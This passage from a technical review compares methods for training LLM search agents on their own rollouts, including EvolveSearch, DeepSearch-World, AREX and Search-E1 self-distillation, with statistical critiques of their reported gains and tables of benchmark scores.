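The test sets are small. EvolveSearch uses test data from Zheng and colleagues, who drew 512 questions from each set except Bamboogle, which has only 125. Each Bamboogle question therefore counts for 0.8 points on that set. The lead over the best RL-only round totals 8.3 points across the seven sets, and Bamboogle contributes 3.5 of them (about 40%), or roughly four questions. The average lead is 1.2 points, but it would be 0.9 if every question counted equally instead of every set.

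Some of those questions may also be faulty. Wan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to screen out questions with bad reference answers, which left only 83 of the 125 in Bamboogle.

Both agents answer the same questions, so the appropriate error estimate uses the difference on each question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only the first agent is right on question $i$, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. With $\bar d$ as the average difference, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error over $n$ questions as

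$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

The standard error depends mainly on how often the agents disagree, because questions on which they agree add almost nothing to the sum. Zhang and colleagues don't publish results for single questions. If two agents get different verdicts on 15% of them, the standard error is about 3.5 points on Bamboogle, 1.7 on each of the larger sets and 0.8 on the seven-set average. Chance alone would then produce a lead of 1.2 points or more on that average, for either agent, about one time in eight. The 2.4-point lead on familiar sets is 2.8 standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to luck in the choice of questions.

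A Bamboogle score of 77.1 isn't possible with one attempt at each of the 125 questions, because every score would be a multiple of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues may have averaged several attempts or left some questions out, but the paper doesn't explain the score. Several attempts per question would make the scores steadier, but wouldn't help with the more serious problem that each agent seems to have been trained only once.

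Retraining an agent with a different random seed produces a different agent. *DAGent* (2026) reports three training runs for each of its RL-trained search agents, with standard deviations of up to 1.6 points on single benchmarks for its own method. If the seven-set average had a standard deviation of only one point across EvolveSearch runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which is more than the lead in question.

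Repeating only the test also changes the score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should in theory make the model deterministic, didn't remove the variation. Rollouts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites this experiment's power analysis, which estimated that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Search questions are shorter tasks, and an average over seven sets is steadier than a score on one benchmark, so EvolveSearch would probably need fewer runs, though still more than one.

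The two first-round rows give a rough check on how much scores vary between runs. If the first EvolveSearch round had no SFT stage, as the published algorithm implies, the rows are repeat runs of the same procedure. They differ by 0.2 points on average and by as much as 1.3 on a single set (HotpotQA). The small average difference would make a 1.2-point lead look fairly solid, but one pair of runs can easily be close by luck.

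Fan, Yao and colleagues (2025) read the paper differently. In *DeepPlanner*, they describe EvolveSearch as having four RL rounds and three SFT rounds, with 16,000 questions already used by the first reported round. In that case, the first EvolveSearch row includes an SFT stage, and the near-tie would mean that this stage gained nothing, so it could no longer be used to estimate noise. The published algorithm, with its empty pool, better supports the first reading.

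Finally, it is unclear what the seven unreported rounds would add. The average rose by 1.4 points in the second round and 0.6 in the third, but both gains are about the size of the noise, so they are not enough to predict the gain in a fourth round.

### More searches

Both the SFT models and the RL models searched more on the test questions from round to round, though most questions still took only three searches. Zhang and colleagues take the increase as a sign that the agent gathers more information.

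This increase in searches can't be attributed to the loop, because no search counts are reported for the control and plain RL can have the same effect. In Zheng and colleagues' DeepResearcher run, which had no SFT stage, the number of tool calls rose for questions of every difficulty and was still rising on four-hop questions after 34 steps.

More searching doesn't always lead to better answers either. Xu and colleagues compared three RL algorithms on seven question sets. The agent trained with PPO averaged 1.97 searches per question and answered 42.2% correctly, while the one trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, averaged 1.35 searches and answered 43.7% correctly. If EvolveSearch searches more than its control, some of its lead may come from the extra searches, which it would also need for every question a user asks.

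### A stronger version of plain RL

The control uses the same settings as EvolveSearch, which makes the comparison clean, but those settings may not suit a long RL run. Plain RL has a lot of room for improvement, and two groups have raised its scores without fine-tuning on saved rollouts. Xu and colleagues raised a Search-R1 agent's average from 40.3% to 42.2% just by removing the prompt's instruction to write out reasoning before each action. Adding a better reward and a different RL algorithm brought it to 44.2%. Wan and colleagues raised their agent's average from 61.4% to 71.1% on a broader test with a judge reward, a different RL algorithm, better training questions and more lenient handling of malformed tool calls.

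These changes and the loop could well be complementary. But a loop may look good because it repairs a problem that better RL wouldn't have, and the control's decline in the third round may be such a problem. Wan and colleagues trained for 320 steps, against about 188 for the control, and saw preliminary signs that more training would help further.

DeepPlanner provides another comparison. It trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model with RL alone and required it to write a plan before searching. Training used 3,072 questions with 8 rollouts each, about a sixteenth of the rollouts in three EvolveSearch rounds. The agent scored 64.4 on the seven sets, below EvolveSearch in DeepPlanner's published table. But the table is misleading because chatgpt-4o-latest marked the DeepPlanner agent's answers, while the EvolveSearch scores come from the training judge. Under chatgpt-4o-latest, the third-round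 EvolveSearch model averages about 61.0, which would put the DeepPlanner agent more than three points ahead.

That comparison is also confounded, because DeepPlanner can read whole pages and OpenAI updated the model behind the name chatgpt-4o-latest from time to time. Within their own system, Fan and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of the SFT stage using RL alone. They doubled the advantage of correct rollouts that used the fewest tool calls for their question, as long as those rollouts used at least two. On its own, this added 0.3 points to the average. Giving more weight to tokens the model was uncertain about added 2.1, and the two changes together added 2.7. Each result seems to come from a single run, so the 0.3-point gain is well within the noise.

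### Controls for a claim of this kind

A builder who wants to show that training on saved rollouts beats RL alone needs at least these:

- Equal RL steps: the control gets as many RL updates and rollouts as all the rounds of the loop combined. Both sides choose their best checkpoint on questions outside the test set.
- Equal data: both use the same questions, with the same search tools and the same limit on searches.
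- The same reward: both train with the same judge and the same format rules.
- An independent judge: a model that played no part in training marks both agents, and people check a sample of its verdicts.
- Repeated seeds: at least three full training runs of each, with results for every question so that others can compute paired errors.

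## Gains in other search agents trained on their own rollouts

EvolveSearch finished only one or two points ahead of plain RL. Other projects report gains of up to 48 points from training agents on their own rollouts, but these figures measure different things. Some compare a trained agent with an untrained one, and others come from small models that learned from a large one. The training runs below also skip the RL part of the loop and go straight from one SFT stage to the next.

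### A large model and its students

In 2023, Aksitov and colleagues started with PaLM 2-L and a set of prompts. The prompts were pieces of Python code for the model to continue, one for each kind of step: deciding whether to search, summarising results, drafting an answer, and checking the draft twice. Of the models they tried, only PaLM 2-L could do this consistently, so it wrote all the rollouts. They ran two generations on the same 2,000 questions:

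1. The prompted large model attempted each question once. After ranking the candidates for each step, they fine-tuned PaLM 2-L and two smaller models, S and XS, on the best ones.
2. The fine-tuned large model attempted each question four times, and they fine-tuned all three sizes on the 8,000 new rollouts.

The scores below are accuracy on Bamboogle, averaged over ten test runs:

| Training data | XS | S | L |
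|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompts only | – | – | 70.3% |
| First generation | 54.4% | 61.9% | 74.0% |
| Second generation | 65.9% | 69.7% | 76.1% |

Only the last column shows self-improvement. The large model trained on its own rollouts and gained 5.8 points. The smaller models generated none of the training data, so their gains come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The 11.5-point rise for XS shows that the large model became a better teacher.

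Better rollouts account for 9 points of that 11.5-point rise, going by the earlier comparison at equal data size. Quadrupling the data added the other 2.5.

The student gained 9 points, which is a little surprising because the teacher had improved by only 3.7 before it generated the second set. Perhaps fine-tuning made the large model's format more consistent, which would help a small model more than it helped the large one. At equal data size, the standard deviation of the XS model's scores between test runs also fell from 3.6 points to 1.7.

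The large model's own gain calls for some caution, because Aksitov and colleagues used Bamboogle to choose the sampling temperature, the checkpoints and whether to run another generation. To guard against overfitting, they wrote 100 new questions, called BamTwoogle, and used them only for the final test. People then marked one run on each set. The large model rose from 68.8% to 74.4% on Bamboogle and from 68.0% to 74.0% on BamTwoogle.

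Together, that is 13 more correct answers out of 225. If one version was marked right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, the gain would be about two standard errors, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The smallest student came within 1.6 points of the prompted large model on Bamboogle but was 5 points behind on the new questions in BamTwoogle.

Aksitov and colleagues had no RL-only control. They also didn't fine-tune the large model on four rollouts per question from its original, prompted version, so we can't tell whether the last 2.1 points came from a better agent or from four times as much data.

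### DeepSearch-World's gains over its base model

Geng and colleagues come closer to self-improvement in a small model. Their loop, DeepSearch-Evolve, trains a 9-billion-parameter agent on rollouts from its own earlier versions and none from a more capable model. In each round, the current model attempts questions in the DeepSearch-World environment with a scaffold of special prompts, progress notes and hints that guide its rollouts. The loop then filters and rewrites these rollouts, uses them for SFT, and has the fine-tuned model generate the next set.

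The base model is Qwen3.5-9B-Instruct. Subtracting the gains that Geng and colleagues report from the final scores gives the base model's results:

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 7.4% | 31.2% | 23.8 |
| GAIA | 23.9% | 61.5% | 37.6 |
| HotpotQA | 45.3% | 93.4% | 48.1 |

These figures compare the start and end of the loop, so they don't show how much each round contributed or whether the gains were shrinking.

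The DeepSearch-World base model's scores look low. EvolveSearch's agent, an older and smaller model, scored 65.4% on HotpotQA after one round, although a different judge marked its answers. The DeepSearch-World base model averaged 4.7 rounds of tool use per question and gathered evidence from a source less than once. After training, it averaged 18.0 rounds and 5.4 evidence calls, so much of the gain may come from searching longer and gathering more evidence. A useful control would be to prompt the base model to keep searching and read several pages before it answers.

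The set-up around a model can also change its score by nearly as much as the DeepSearch-World agent gained on BrowseComp. *AREX* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a 122-billion-parameter research agent that scores 82.5% on BrowseComp when it can condense its notes and resume research after a low-confidence answer. The same trained model scores 59.6% without those two abilities.

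Leaked answers are another problem for BrowseComp. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Glasseek* that agents retrieved reference answers, and sometimes earlier agents' solutions, from the web. The researchers blocked sites known to host benchmarks and filtered search queries and results that mentioned a benchmark by name. Without such filters, leaks could inflate gains as well as scores, because an agent that makes four times as many calls has more chances to find a leaked answer.

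The most useful comparison for DeepSearch-World is on its own validation questions, where the search results are fixed: ordinary SFT scored 25.0 and the full method scored 31.9. The scaffold and the rewriting seem to add about seven points, far less than the headline gains. Without the rewritten hints, the score fell well below ordinary SFT. Rollouts from a scaffolded agent may be worse training data than ordinary ones unless the builder turns the hints into reasoning that the agent could plausibly have written alone.

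The agent also scores far below others of its size on BrowseComp, at 31.2%. Pang and colleagues report 61.6% for their 9-billion-parameter agent, and *Bathys* (2026), a report on search agents of two sizes, gives 66.5% for its 9-billion-parameter model, which can check its answers and try again. The smaller *AREX* model reaches 70.7% with 4 billion parameters. All three were trained with RL, and the AREX models also learned from stronger models' rollouts. These agents also differ from DeepSearch-World's in their training questions and in how they manage long searches, so their higher scores don't establish that DeepSearch-World needs an RL stage.

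### Does the scaffold count as outside help?

Geng and colleagues claim only that the agent was trained without distillation from more capable models. This seems right, because the scaffolded teacher and the student are the same model. But the teacher uses information that the student won't have.

The planning prompts and progress notes are a milder kind of help. People designed them, but they organise what the agent already knows without adding facts about the question. EvolveSearch also gives its agent a prescribed format and instructions, so it would be odd to disqualify DeepSearch-World for its prompts and notes.

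The hints are different because the later ones can name an entity on the path to the answer. EvolveSearch also uses hidden information, the reference answers, but only to grade finished rollouts. The builder can use those grades to choose which of 16 attempts to keep, but not to supply a missing name to an attempt that is about to fail.

Suppose answering a question requires identifying a crater named after an artist, and the agent has spent several searches on the wrong crater. In EvolveSearch, this rollout would probably fail and never enter the training pool. In DeepSearch-World, a hint can name the right crater, the agent can finish the search, and the rewritten rollout can become a training example. DeepSearch-World therefore gets successful rollouts on questions the agent couldn't solve unaided, which ordinary rejection sampling misses.

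The scaffold counts as outside help, but it is easy to produce. The random walk that generates a question also records the intermediate answers, so no stronger model has to write anything. The method can't be used in the same way on questions from real users, because they don't come with a list of entities to find.

The benchmark results are still valid despite the hints used in training. BrowseComp and GAIA supply no such hints, so the agent must have learned something it can use without them. It is unclear how much of its improvement depended on being told the missing names. Running the training loop with only the early, general hints would answer this. If the agent improved almost as much, the result would be better evidence of what a model can learn from its own searches.

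### Replacing a stronger model's rollouts

The AREX agents first learned from rollouts that strong teacher models produced using the same search tools. Once an agent has learned from such rollouts, its developers can replace them with the agent's own, which may be better training examples. GLM-4.5's developers made this replacement without measuring its effect, but *AREX* includes a small controlled test of it.

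(The "recursive self-improvement" in the full title of *AREX* is something else. There, the agent checks and revises its answer to one question, and its weights don't change.)

The test compares two copies of the same 122-billion-parameter starting model:

- The direct-training copy learned from the original browsing rollouts.
- For the self-distillation copy, an agent that had already learned to browse attempted the same problems again. The AREX team then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the rollouts that passed their checks.

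The direct-training copy scored 52.3% on BrowseComp and the self-distillation copy scored 57.1%. Both used the same problems and matched settings for training and testing, so this is a cleaner comparison than most in this area. If the AREX team tested on all 1,266 BrowseComp questions and exactly one of the two copies answered correctly on 30% of them, the 4.8-point difference would be about three standard errors. This estimate excludes variation between training runs, and there seems to have been only one run of each kind.

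The AREX team suggest that the new rollouts may suit the model better because they resemble what it would have written itself, and that they may also contain more consistent search decisions and cleaner reasoning. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that the gain came from a second round of selection, in which the problems were attempted again and only accepted attempts were kept. Repeating the process with the original teachers might have helped too.

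Self-distillation also took more compute, because it required training the intermediate agent and running all its searches before the second training run. That compute could have been used for more problems or for RL. The comparison therefore shows that the regenerated rollouts were better training data, but not that regenerating them was the best use of the compute.

Despite the gain, the AREX team left this step out of the final system. They had tested it only on an early version that had fewer tools, lacked the agent's methods for condensing notes and revising answers, and hadn't yet had the later training that focused on key steps. They didn't know whether the full system would show the same gain. They also warned that self-generated rollouts could inherit or amplify the intermediate agent's biases and mistakes. They present the method as a promising direction for future work.

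For comparison, replacing the full system's step-by-step version of RL with standard GRPO lowered the score by 3.1 points, and mixing the two main kinds of training data from the start, instead of introducing them in sequence, lowered it by 5.0. Adding self-distillation would be worthwhile if it still raised the score by nearly five points. But the gain may be smaller, because the final agent already scores 82.5% and the other changes may already fix some of the same problems.

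### Agents that explore websites

In *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also trained browsing agents first on a stronger model's rollouts and then on the agents' own. The agents learn to explore a website and write notes on it before anyone asks a question about it. They later read these notes when answering questions about the site.

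The reward for a set of notes $\mathcal{K}$ is the improvement it brings:

$$R(\mathcal{K})=\text{success rate with }\mathcal{K}-\text{success rate without notes}$$

Suppose a site has 30 training questions, and the agent answers 9 correctly without notes and 15 with notes. The reward is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The agent needs questions and reference answers to calculate this reward during training, but not when it later explores an unfamiliar site.

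Training started with SFT on rollouts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the best of three attempts for each site. Then, in two rounds of rejection sampling, the agent explored the sites several times and learned from the rollouts that led to the most useful notes.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues ruled out GRPO because it would take too much compute. The Gemini rollouts averaged about 375 steps and 3,300 tokens per step, or about 1.2 million tokens each. With groups of 16, as in EvolveSearch, a single site would need about 6,000 exploration steps. If the site had 30 questions, grading the notes would also take 480 attempts to answer them. Rejection sampling needs many of the same rollouts, but the builder can collect and grade them separately from training.

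They tested two agents on subsets of WebWalker and WebVoyager, two benchmarks for finding information and completing tasks on websites:

| Agent and benchmark | No notes | Gemini's notes | After SFT | After rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, WebWalker | 22.0% | 29.9% | 38.2% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, WebVoyager | 41.1% | 55.9% | 51.5% | 57.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, WebWalker | 16.3% | 31.3% | 28.6% | 37.5% |
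| Seed-OSS-36B, WebVoyager | 39.9% | 56.8% | 56.0% | 56.8% |

The paper reports a headline gain of about 20 points. On average, about three quarters of that came from SFT on Gemini's rollouts. Training on the agents' own rollouts added 2.7, 5.9, 8.9 and 0.8 points in the four rows. The WebVoyager percentages imply only about 170 questions, so the 0.8-point gain is one or two more correct answers.

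After SFT alone, the Qwen agent was already eight points ahead on WebWalker of the version with notes from Gemini, its teacher. Choosing the best of three teacher attempts may explain part of this, since the Gemini notes in the test had no such selection. Zhang, Ma and colleagues credit the reward and the rejection sampling for the Qwen agent's lead over its teacher. The Seed agent fits their explanation better, since it was behind after SFT and six points ahead after rejection sampling.

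Most of the improvement came from SFT and the first round of rejection sampling. The second round generally brought marginal gains, and some scores fell slightly. No control used the same compute to generate more Gemini rollouts, so even the 8.9-point gain doesn't show that the agent's own rollouts were a better use of that compute.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues class WebEvolver with agents that improve by attempting set tasks and learning from the scored results. WebEvolver trains a world model alongside its browsing agent. The world model predicts the page that will appear after each action, so it can stand in for a web server and supply extra training rollouts. During a real task, the agent can also use the model to preview the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

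The reported gain is about 10% over earlier self-improving agents, on tests that include WebVoyager and the web tasks in GAIA. This isn't comparable to the gains above, because it combines better training with extra computation at test time and is measured against other people's agents. I also expect imagined pages to suit navigation better than search, because a predicted menu is useful if its links are roughly right, while an imagined article may contain false facts that a search agent could learn to rely on.

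### The gains side by side

The gains below are measured from different starting points, so a larger number doesn't mean a better method. EvolveSearch is the only system in the table with an RL-only control, and it has the smallest clear gain. The other comparisons don't show what RL alone would have achieved with the same compute.

| System | Model size | Rounds | Gain in points | Nearest control |
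|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolveSearch | 7 billion | 3 | 1.2 over the best RL-only round, average of seven sets | RL only, with the same questions and settings |
| ReST meets ReAct, large model | PaLM 2-L | 2 | 5.8 over the prompted model, Bamboogle | None with RL or equal compute |
| ReST meets ReAct, smallest model | PaLM 2-XS | 2, with the large model's rollouts | 11.5 from first to second generation, Bamboogle | Equal data: 9.0 |
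| DeepSearch-World | 9 billion | Repeated | 23.8 over the base model, BrowseComp | Ordinary SFT: 6.9 on validation questions |
| AREX self-distillation test | 122 billion, 10 billion active | 1 | 4.8 over direct training, BrowseComp | Same problems and settings, but more compute |
| World-knowledge exploration | 30 and 36 billion | 2 | 0.8 to 8.9 over the SFT model, WebWalker and WebVoyager | None with RL or equal compute |

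## Imitating rollouts or distilling from them

All the loops described so far use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model to reproduce rollouts. Search-E1, a search agent from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, uses its successful rollouts as hints instead. The model learns to search as it would if it had been given the queries that worked last time, a method called on-policy self-distillation. Kuaishou also ran the loop with SFT in place of self-distillation, which is the most direct test so far of whether SFT is a good way to feed rollouts back into training.

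### One round of Search-E1

1. Run GRPO with five rollouts per question and a reward for exact-match answers. This takes 200 updates in the first round and 100 in later ones.
2. Have the resulting model attempt each of those questions five more times.
3. For each question with at least one correct attempt, choose the correct rollout with the fewest searches. Keep its queries, in order, and delete the thoughts, search results and answer.
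4. Freeze a copy of the model. This copy is the teacher, and the version that continues training is the student.
5. Have the student write a new rollout from the ordinary prompt, without the saved queries.
6. Give the teacher the same question, the saved queries and the student's rollout. At each position where the student wrote a token, compute the teacher's probabilities for that token and all the alternatives, and move the student's probabilities towards them.
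7. After at most 100 such updates, start the next GRPO stage from the student.

The teacher and student start with identical weights, so the only difference between them is the list of queries, which averages 41 tokens.

One of the questions in *Search-E1* asks when the father of Alexander of Masovia died. After the first GRPO stage, the model's first search returned the father's name, Siemowit IV. Its second query was about Alexander again, and it answered with Alexander's own date of death. A later successful rollout supplied two queries: one for Alexander's father, and one for the date of death of Siemowit IV. A teacher with this list should favour the name "Siemowit" at the start of the second query. The final model did search for Siemowit IV and got the date right, again with two searches. (A single example can't show that distillation caused the change.)

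The saved queries still contain some hidden information, because the second one names the father, who is the intermediate answer. If the student hasn't found the father yet, the teacher may favour his name anyway, and training encourages the student to guess. DeepSearch-World's later hints carry the same risk. The saved queries never appear in the student's rollout, so unlike those hints, they don't need rewriting.

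### How the loss differs from SFT

In a simple form, the distillation loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{v}P_T(v)\,\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)}$$

where $p$ runs over the $N$ positions at which the student wrote a token, and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. $P_T(v)$ and $P_S(v)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for $v$ at that position. The loss is zero when the two agree everywhere. The full version also caps each term at 10, so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate an update.

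Suppose the student is about to write its second query, and each candidate name is one token. The student gives "Alexander" a probability of 0.6, "Siemowit" 0.3 and everything else 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The loss at this position is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.6) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.61. Training raises the student's probability for "Siemowit" towards 0.8 and then stops. SFT on a rollout with "Siemowit" at this position would have a loss of −log 0.3, or about 1.20, and would keep pushing the probability towards 1. SFT is the special case in which the target gives all the probability to one token.

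SFT and self-distillation also differ in whose text the loss covers. SFT trains on a saved rollout, which shows what to do after that rollout's own first query. If the model later opens with a worse query, it is in a situation that the training text never contained. Self-distillation trains on the student's new rollouts, so when the student writes a bad query, the teacher supplies a target for what comes next. This requires the student to keep running new searches throughout the stage. On the team's hardware, a distillation update took 66 seconds and a GRPO update took 60, including 44 seconds in each case to write new rollouts.

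### Scores by stage

The Kuaishou team trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The agent searched an offline copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, got three passages per query and could search at most four times. They tested it by exact match on the same seven question sets that EvolveSearch used. The averages for the instruction-tuned models were:

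| After stage | 3B-Instruct | 7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, round 1 | 0.415 | 0.449 |
| Distillation, round 1 | 0.421 | 0.458 |
| GRPO, round 2 | 0.429 | 0.472 |
| Distillation, round 2 | 0.434 | 0.482 |
| GRPO, round 3 | 0.437 | – |
| Distillation, round 3 | 0.440 | – |

Every stage raised the score. After its first GRPO stage, the smaller model gained 2.5 points, 1.4 of them from distillation stages, and the larger model gained 3.3, 1.9 of them from distillation stages.

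Unlike EvolveSearch's agent, this one hardly searched more as it improved. The smaller model's searches per question rose from 2.03 to 2.12, while the share of searches that returned the reference answer rose from 49.1% to 54.3%. The gain therefore seems to come from better queries.

### SFT in place of distillation

The team then changed the reuse stage of the 3B-Instruct loop and kept the three-round schedule:

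| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO only | 0.426 |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on the chosen rollouts | 0.428 |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on their queries alone | 0.424 |
| All distillation after the first GRPO stage | 0.430 |
| All distillation after the last GRPO stage | 0.432 |
| GRPO alternating with distillation | 0.440 |

SFT added 0.2 points to plain GRPO, which is well within the noise. Over three training runs each, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for the full method and 0.7 for GRPO alone. The 1.4-point gap between them is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. The 1.2-point gap between distillation and SFT is less certain, because *Search-E1* reports no standard deviation for the SFT version. If the SFT score comes from a single run, the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors.

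More GRPO didn't close the gap. A control with 700 GRPO updates, as many as all the stages of the full loop combined, peaked at 0.427 and then fell to 0.422. The control ran for only 11.8 hours, compared with 17.4 for the full loop, but more time would probably not have helped because its score was already falling.

The comparison may have put SFT at a disadvantage, though. The team pass a checkpoint to the next round only if it keeps at least 85% of its policy entropy, a rule they designed for distillation. SFT removed about half the entropy over 100 updates. If entropy fell at a steady rate, only the first saved checkpoint, after 20 updates, would have met the rule. In the second round of the distillation version, the rule selected the checkpoint after 60 updates. The SFT stage also used the same learning rate and choice of rollouts as the distillation stage, and the team report no search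 for settings that suit SFT better.

Distillation with the wrong settings does no better than SFT. When the team reversed the divergence, so that it averaged over the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's, the score was 0.428.

Part of the gain also comes from preferring short rollouts, which doesn't require distillation. In another control, GRPO gave correct rollouts rewards between 1.0 and 1.1, with the highest going to the one that used the fewest searches. This version reached 0.433, nearly halfway from the best GRPO-only score to the full method's. It is much simpler to build because it needs no teacher or separate stage.

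### Why the teacher gets only the queries

Showing the teacher more of the successful rollout made the student worse:

| What the teacher gets | Average score | Searches per question | Searches that return the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries in order | 0.440 | 2.12 | 54.3% |
| Queries in random order | 0.431 | 2.09 | 51.8% |
| Queries and search results | 0.428 | 1.74 | 50.1% |
| Queries and final answer | 0.425 | 1.91 | 48.7% |
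| The full rollout | 0.420 | 1.38 | 46.2% |
| Nothing extra | 0.426 | 2.05 | 52.0% |

A teacher with the full rollout in its prompt already has the answer, so it gives a low probability to searching again and a high probability to answering now. The student learns to match these probabilities, but at test time its prompt doesn't contain the answer. It therefore searches less and answers from weaker evidence, which is why it scores below plain GRPO.

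The result for shuffled queries suggests that the teacher uses the list as a plan. Most of the loss from shuffling was on multi-hop sets, where the second query usually depends on the result of the first.

The choice of rollout matters less than what the teacher gets from it. The score was 0.440 with the fewest-searches rule, 0.435 with a random correct rollout, 0.429 with the correct rollout that had the most searches, and 0.420 with a rollout chosen at random regardless of correctness. The team attributes the advantage of short rollouts to redundant queries becoming part of the plan, so that the teacher favours them as much as the useful ones. That makes sense, but the half-point difference between the shortest rollout and a random correct one is no larger than the variation between training runs.

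A preference for short rollouts can select lucky guesses, as with SlimSearcher. Deleting the thoughts and the answer reduces this risk somewhat, because the teacher isn't given a remembered answer to pass on. But the published rule sets no minimum number of searches, so it would select a correct rollout with none, whose empty list could encourage the student not to search. The average number of searches rose slightly during training, so this can't have been a serious problem here.

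### How far this applies to EvolveSearch

The main reason to be cautious about dropping EvolveSearch's SFT stage is that EvolveSearch restarts from the base model, which has had no search training. The saved rollouts are its only link to earlier rounds, so SFT on them could be valuable. Search-E1 continues from the latest model, so its SFT version trains the RL model on texts that this model can already produce. SFT could be nearly useless there because the model may have little left to learn from those texts.

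EvolveSearch also selects the correct rollouts with the most searches, while the other loop selects short ones, perhaps because imitation needs examples of persistence and a hint works better if it is short. EvolveSearch also takes its reward from a judge model, draws questions from four sets instead of two, and allows its agent ten searches instead of four. A rollout with three wasted queries may be a poor hint for an agent limited to four.

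Distillation kept its advantage when the Kuaishou team relaxed some of these conditions. With a limit of eight searches, the 3B-Instruct model averaged 0.389 on the multi-hop sets with distillation, against 0.371 with GRPO alone. With live Google results, which consist of titles and snippets as in EvolveSearch, the scores were 0.389 and 0.372. Distillation also beat GRPO by 1.3 to 1.6 points on three newer or different models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. None of these experiments included an SFT version, so they support distillation over plain GRPO but provide little evidence about how it compares with SFT.

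### Self-distillation over long searches

The gap between a teacher with hints and a student without them becomes extreme on BrowseComp-style questions, which can take dozens of searches. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, measured it on 50 training questions with an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the live web and reads pages. With the question alone, the agent was right 46% of the time and took 17.7 turns. When its prompt also contained short pieces of evidence, it was right 82% of the time but took only 3.5 turns, so a student that learns to match such a teacher will learn to stop early.

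They compared four ways of training on a subset of BrowseComp, after 50 updates each:

| Training | Accuracy | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 12.8% | 36.1 |
| Direct self-distillation | 11.8% | 30.9 |
| GRPO with teacher weights on single tokens | 11.8% | 35.5 |
| GRPO with teacher weights on whole steps | 14.5% | 37.5 |

The last row is their own method, Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization (SSPO). The reward still decides whether training makes a rollout more or less likely, and the teacher only changes by how much. SSPO leaves correct rollouts alone. In a failed rollout with a negative advantage, it multiplies the advantage of every token in a step by

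$$w=\min\left(\frac{P_S(\text{step})}{P_T(\text{step})},\ 1.2\right)$$

where $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to the whole step, meaning the thought and the tool call together. If the teacher finds a step twice as likely as the student does, the penalty halves. If the teacher finds it less likely, the penalty grows by up to 20%. A good query in a failed search can thus escape most of the blame. These probabilities are products over many tokens, so small differences add up. When the teacher finds each of 100 tokens just 2% more likely, the weight is already down to 0.14.

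In the full tests, SSPO scored 15.7% on BrowseComp, 49.3% on GAIA and 73.0% on FRAMES, a Google set that tests factual accuracy and reasoning. GRPO scored 13.6%, 47.3% and 69.8%. The extra teacher pass added about 5% to the time per update. That figure excludes the work of collecting evidence for about 6,000 questions, which Wu and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. When the teacher received no evidence, only notice that the student's answer was wrong, SSPO scored 12.4% on the subset, slightly below GRPO. Unlike Search-E1, SSPO therefore depends on outside help.

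The failure of direct self-distillation here doesn't refute Search-E1's method. The teacher in the failed attempt had evidence in its prompt, which also hurt performance in the Kuaishou team's ablations. The loss compared probabilities only for the token that the student had written, and it replaced the GRPO objective instead of alternating with it. A list of queries might be a safer hint for long searches too, but a BrowseComp rollout can contain dozens of queries, and the later ones often name candidate answers. *Search-E1* doesn't test limits above 12 searches, so it's unknown whether its method works for rollouts that long.

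### Mixed results in a wider comparison

Self-distillation without RL can fail on short searches as well. In *Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher short written advice, which they call skills, on how to do the task. On the same seven question sets, a 3-billion-parameter model trained by self-distillation alone scored 0.0%, compared with 36.4% for GRPO and 31.7% before training. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2%, compared with 42.0% for GRPO. The reward seems necessary to keep such training from failing.

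Adding self-distillation to GRPO as a second loss brought the scores to 44.6% and 47.0%. Most of the gains come from Bamboogle, where the smaller model scored 26.4% with GRPO alone and 66.1% with both losses. The untrained model scored 59.7% there, so the GRPO score may come from a different test set-up. On the other six sets, the average gain was 3.0 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger.

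It is also doubtful whether this combined version distils anything. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the teacher's scores have no effect on the gradient in the implementation Lu and colleagues released. The second loss is a constant times $\log P_T-\log P_S$ for the token the student wrote. Since the teacher is frozen, reducing this loss only raises $P_S$, so the student becomes more confident in whatever it wrote, including in failed rollouts. Lu and colleagues' main method, which scored 43.4% and 49.0%, avoids this by giving more weight to tokens the teacher favours.

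In October 2026, Zhong and colleagues compared ten self-distillation methods for agents with GRPO, using the same tools and test questions for all of them. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes for 100 updates. The search test had 3,125 questions from the usual seven sets:

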